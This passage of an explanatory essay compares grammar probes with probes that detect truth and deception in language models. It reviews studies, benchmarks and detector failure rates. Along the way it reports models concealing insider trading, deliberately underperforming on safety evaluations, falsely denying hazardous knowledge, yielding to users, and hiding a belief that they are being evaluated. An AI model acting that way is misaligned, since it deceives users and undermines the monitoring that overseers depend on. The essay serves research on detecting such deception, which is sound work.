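Some linguists think comparisons of this kind are a mistake. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that models analyse strings of words by their probabilities, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Models also need enormous amounts of text, while children learn from far less. In addition, models can learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has. The paper cites studies in which models learned English written backwards about as well as normal English.

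Futrell and Mahowald take the middle position that models cannot replace linguistic theory but can show how a system might learn and represent linguistic structure. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to critics, they argue that learning from strings does not limit a model to representing strings. People also learn language from a stream of sound. Ahuja and colleagues, whom they cite, provide good evidence for this argument. They trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject, so the models could have learned that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are".

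The evidence on impossible languages is mixed. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study they worked on in which every altered version of English was harder for models to learn than English. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the hardest version had randomly shuffled words and so was not a language. Even if models can learn backwards English easily, that mainly shows how wide a range of languages they could learn, and does not show which structures they find in normal English.

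Much of this debate is about whether models can explain human language, not whether human grammar can describe models. Children and models may learn in very different ways and still both form a category of nouns. The results on agreement and the interventions on grammatical number make it harder to maintain that models form no structures at all.

Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write English by reading everything people have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like human ones. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists would learn a great deal by studying the aliens either way, which is a good reason to study language models but doesn't give us reason to expect their features to match human grammar.

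They doubt that researchers will ever find a neat grammatical algorithm in a model, and they do not expect one in a brain either. Like the instrumentalist view of categories, their view draws on Dennett. They hold that a grammatical description can be a "real pattern" even if no single part of a system corresponds to it. For example, "subject" could be a good description of a model whose information about subjects is spread over many components.

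## Do probes for truth and deception face the same problem?

Researchers also train probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, or whether it is trying to mislead its user. A reliable probe of this kind would be very useful because it could detect a lie that the model's words don't reveal. Like a grammar probe, it learns from labeled examples. A collection of true and false sentences, or of honest and deceptive answers, takes the place of the treebank, and a definition of lying takes the place of the annotation scheme. A high score shows that the model's activity matches those labels, but the model may still distinguish truth from falsehood, or honesty from deception, differently than the labels do.

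### True sentences and negated ones

Azaria and Mitchell published one of the first truth probes in 2023, along with about 6,000 labeled sentences on topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained it on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining one and on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers. Guessing would score about 50%.

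| Topic | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the probes were also trained on the original sentences about the same topic and negated sentences about the other topic. They still did only slightly better than guessing.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a geometric explanation for such failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024). On their account, truth takes up two dimensions in a model's vectors. One direction separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and the other reverses when a sentence is negated. Suppose a model stores one number for each direction:

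- true, without negation: (1, 1)
- false, without negation: (−1, −1)
- true, with negation: (1, −1)
- false, with negation: (−1, 1)

The two numbers always agree in sentences without a negation, so a probe trained only on those sentences could rely on either number. A probe with the weights (1, 2) and a threshold of zero would classify all of them correctly and every negated sentence wrongly. Real probes are less extreme, but this would explain how accuracy on negated sentences can fall below chance. Training on both kinds of sentence would favour the weights (1, 0), which use only the first number.

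Levinstein and Herrmann expect the problem to remain even if researchers add negated sentences. Researchers can label a sentence with confidence only if hardly anyone disputes it, so the true sentences in a training set also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe could detect any of these properties and still score well. Agents and subjects pose a similar problem because they coincide in most English sentences.

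### Looking for truth without labels

In contrast-consistent search, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. They gave the model pairs of opposite statements, such as a question answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two statements, training minimizes the average of

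$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The formula does not depend on which statement is true.

Accuracy was often above 80%, but it was only 62% for GPT-J, the one model in the study that predicts each word from the words before it, as most current language models do. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had adjusted the vectors beforehand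 to hide this difference.

Any property that always differs between the two members of a pair can produce a loss of zero. "True and commonly believed" passes the same test, because its probability and the probability of its opposite also add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) similarly found that such methods pick out prominent features that need not be knowledge. As with clustering, a method without labels finds whatever stands out, and researchers still have to establish whether "truth" is the right name for it.

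### One direction for truth or several?

Later studies disagree on whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes generalize well, and more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes fail to transfer between tasks and concludes that models probably have several incompatible representations of truth. The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes transferred well to simple logical variants of a sentence but less well to general-knowledge quizzes, and another study in which probes generalized better after training on more than 40 datasets.

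Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

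Probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted its true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked only whether statements were true would be marked wrong on these, so part of the failure comes from how the researchers defined lying.

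A single probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well as the best specialized probes. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist alongside specialized ones, and that training on one domain often fails to find them. They also show that probes can look more different than they are. The usual measure of similarity between two probes, the cosine of the angle between their weights, treats all directions alike, even those along which the vectors hardly vary. Their alternative takes account of this variation, which the matrix Σ describes:

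$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

For example, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so the two probes seem nearly opposite. But if the vectors have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them, the new measure is 0.998 and the probes almost always agree. The new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This result weakens arguments for separate kinds of truth that rely on low similarity between probes, but not those that rely on probes failing to transfer.

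The probe trained on all the data shows that a general distinction is decodable, but not that the model uses it. When Ying and colleagues moved the model's vectors along specialized directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Moving them along the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence. The direction that best matches the human concept of truth may therefore play little part in how the model arrives at true answers.

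### What counts as deception?

Researchers can check the label "true" against the facts, but deception also depends on what the speaker believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Many training sets instead label an answer deceptive if the model was prompted to deceive.

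The table applies these definitions to four imaginary cases. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Contradicts the assistant's usual view | Strategic deception | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A model told to deceive gives a true and helpful answer | No | No | Yes |
| A model denies knowing a dangerous fact that it knows | Yes | Possibly | No |
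| A model gives a true answer in order to mislead | No | Yes | No |

Even with a definition of deception, it can be hard to label examples. Smith and colleagues compare some models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just have learned to respond that way to the name. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes.

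Role-play makes deception even harder to label. In one test from a widely used honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to report to the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also wrote "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of the person who had written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. The benchmark would label the answer dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

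A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had great difficulty getting it to give up the claim. They think the prompt may have altered its belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake.

### Training on an instruction to deceive

The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) avoids many of these judgments by learning from instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that they inserted simple facts as the model's replies to two different prompts. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asked it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe had to identify from the model's vectors which prompt preceded the reply. The version that Natarajan and colleagues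 use leaves out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe receives "The blue whale is the" but not "largest".

Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. In the insider trading test, a model acting as a trading bot uses a confidential tip, and its boss then asks whether it had inside information. The probe transferred impressively to these tests from training sentences about whales. However, it also flagged some completely honest answers, and in later tests, probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play.

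To see how much the wording of the prompts mattered, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The pair of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts for only 2.5%. They also wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including exaggeration, bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

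| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single pair of prompts on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Like the comparison of UD with SUD, this experiment changes the definition while keeping the model and method the same, but here the definition mattered much more. In one dataset where the model lies under pressure, the score rose from 0.374, well below chance, to 0.697 with prompts about dishonesty under pressure. The last row somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the best of many probes scores highest partly by luck. Probes trained directly on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the vectors did contain ways to separate honest answers from deceptive ones, but the ordinary probes had learned a different division.

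### Told to lie and lying

A model can disobey an instruction to deceive, so the prompt is an imperfect label for the answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often "the prompt was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" when both prompts are equally common:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Here each d is the share of answers that are lies under that prompt. If the model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, labels based on the prompt match labels based on actual lying in 79% of cases. A probe that identified the prompt perfectly would misjudge whether the answer was a lie about one time in five. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted replies that contained no true or false claim about the matter. Probes could still identify which prompt the model had received,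 so success at that task doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, including some from characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. To rule out clues from the prompt, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character description. Many of the probes then failed to separate them.

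The researchers suspected that the probes relied on properties that usually accompany truth, so they built three tests in which those properties accompanied falsehood. In one, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The second test used false answers that were more likely than true ones, and the third used a character who privately held a false belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, these tests cover only the shortcuts the researchers thought of.

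### "I do not know the answer."

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where the words of an answer cannot reveal whether it is a lie. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four models. In one part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B in this part, 125 are denials of knowledge. A rule that only checks for a denial would score an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

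The researchers then compared only the answers that read "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To separate them, they looked for a direction that represents knowledge instead of lying. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denials after each. The direction runs from the average vector for the unanswerable questions to the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

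This approach requires a reliable way to establish what the model knows and applies only to lies about knowledge, but it doesn't need examples of lies or a general definition of deception.

The same question about belief arises with models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models from earlier studies often did not believe the opposite of what they said, which makes those studies' results hard to interpret. They trained 13 new models whose step-by-step reasoning gives evidence of the hidden belief. According to a post on the study, detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had caused the lying, but every detector that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse when training had caused it.

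### Misleading with the truth

In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, which was false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether truth probes would catch answers like this. The test had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. The table gives the share of each type of answer that the probes flagged.

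| Model and training data | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single sentences | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, short dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, single sentences | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, short dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes detected fewer misleading answers than false ones. Putting the training sentences after a question narrowed the gap, perhaps because a false statement is easier to recognize as deceptive in a conversation. Some of the misleading answers were barely relevant to the question. One question was about the diet of the hippopotamus, and the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The probes trained on dialogues may therefore have detected irrelevance as well as deception.

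Berger uses these results to argue against a claim by Smith and colleagues that detecting known falsehoods would be enough to catch every case of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues suggest interrogating a model after each test and checking whether its answers are false. That might catch some misleading answers, but a model could mislead its questioner again without lying, as Bronston did.

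### A diamond and its coordinates

The problem of categories has a more general form in research on AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal. To predict that video correctly, the AI would have to represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is to train a "reporter" that uses this hidden information to answer questions.

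People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know what happened, but two different reporters would give the same answers on those cases. One translates what the AI represents into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters. Training on human labels does not favour the first reporter, and if people mislabel some cases, it favours the second, which reproduces their mistakes. A truth probe that has learned to detect what is commonly believed rather than what is true fails in the same way.

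Even a perfect translator has to connect two ways of dividing up the world. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI might store what is present at every point in space. Such a difference in categories is called an ontology mismatch. ARC describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty, and calls the closely related problem of matching their categories ontology identification.

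Locating the diamond is an easy case because a simple rule turns coordinates into locations as people describe them, much as fixed rules turn UD trees into SUD ones. But if a robber ground the diamond to powder and left it on its stand, the coordinates could be completely accurate without settling whether "the diamond" was still there, because that depends on what people mean by the word. A model might likewise represent what the user expects, what the assistant usually says and what follows from the prompt, without a single feature for lying. A probe could still combine these representations well enough to match human labels in familiar cases.

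### Does translation into text help?

Some researchers now translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, so they don't have to choose a set of labels in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The first copy receives a vector from the original model and writes a description of it.
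2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. A probe would have found them only if someone had thought to train one for that belief.

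In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its goal of fully explaining how models work and would focus on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Translating that activity into text is one way to inspect it.

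Translation removes the fixed list of labels, but the descriptions still use human words. A long description could express a feature that combines plural nouns with surnames ending in -s, but a short one might mention only the plurals. The method has an advantage over an ordinary probe because a poor reconstruction shows that the description left something out, though not what.

The words in a description may also not have their usual meaning. The two copies train together, so they could learn to use "deceptive" for a pattern that has little to do with deception and still reconstruct the vector well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, though they found that descriptions became more informative during training. One test would be to reword a description without changing its meaning. If the second copy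 could no longer reconstruct the vector, it had probably relied on the exact words as a code.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trains a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction in the model under study, instead of describing the direction. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it, which is not possible with a description. In one test, the examples activated 89% of features from a sparse autoencoder that the method had not seen in training. But someone still has to decide what the examples have in common. Ten texts in which a character tells a lie could come from a feature for lying, for fiction or for conflict between people.

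Translation therefore moves much of the problem into the translator's vocabulary and the reader's interpretation. It is better for discovering features nobody was looking for, but it helps less with determining whether a model is lying, because a monitor that searches the descriptions for lies still needs a definition of lying.

### Where the parallel breaks down

A detector can work without matching the human concept of lying. If every lie in some setting were a denial of knowledge and no honest answer were, a rule that flagged denials would be perfect there. It would fail when people asked questions the model really could not answer, because it would flag honest denials as lies. The same holds for grammar probes, but users of a deception probe are more likely to depend on it in unfamiliar situations. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough clear examples of strategic deception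 to test whether a detector would work on it.

Grammar also has rival schemes that linguists have worked out in detail, so researchers can label every word under two schemes and compare the results. Definitions of deception rarely come with rules for difficult cases. A comparable experiment would label the same answers under several definitions and include the role-play and misleading answers on which those definitions disagree. Researchers could then see which definition a probe learns most easily and which answers it gets wrong under each.

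Truth probes have one advantage over grammar probes. Whether the Earth orbits the sun doesn't depend on an annotation scheme, unlike the choice of "has" or "pushed" as the head of "has pushed". Christiano and colleagues likewise prefer to ask their imaginary AI about objective facts, such as whether the camera shows what is really happening, rather than ask whether the AI is lying. For a deception probe, researchers need such facts and also have to establish what the model believes, which may change with the prompt.

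Errors also have different consequences. A part-of-speech probe that is wrong about 3% of words is still useful for research. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on Liars' Bench, and at settings that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. The best of these detectors would flag about 47 of the lies and 999 honest answers, so someone would have to check more than a thousand answers to find those 47 lies.

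Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a probe suited to each. This is sensible when the danger is known in advance, such as a trading bot that hides its sources. It offers less protection against kinds of deception that nobody has described. Combining many probes would also produce more false alarms unless each probe had a stricter threshold.
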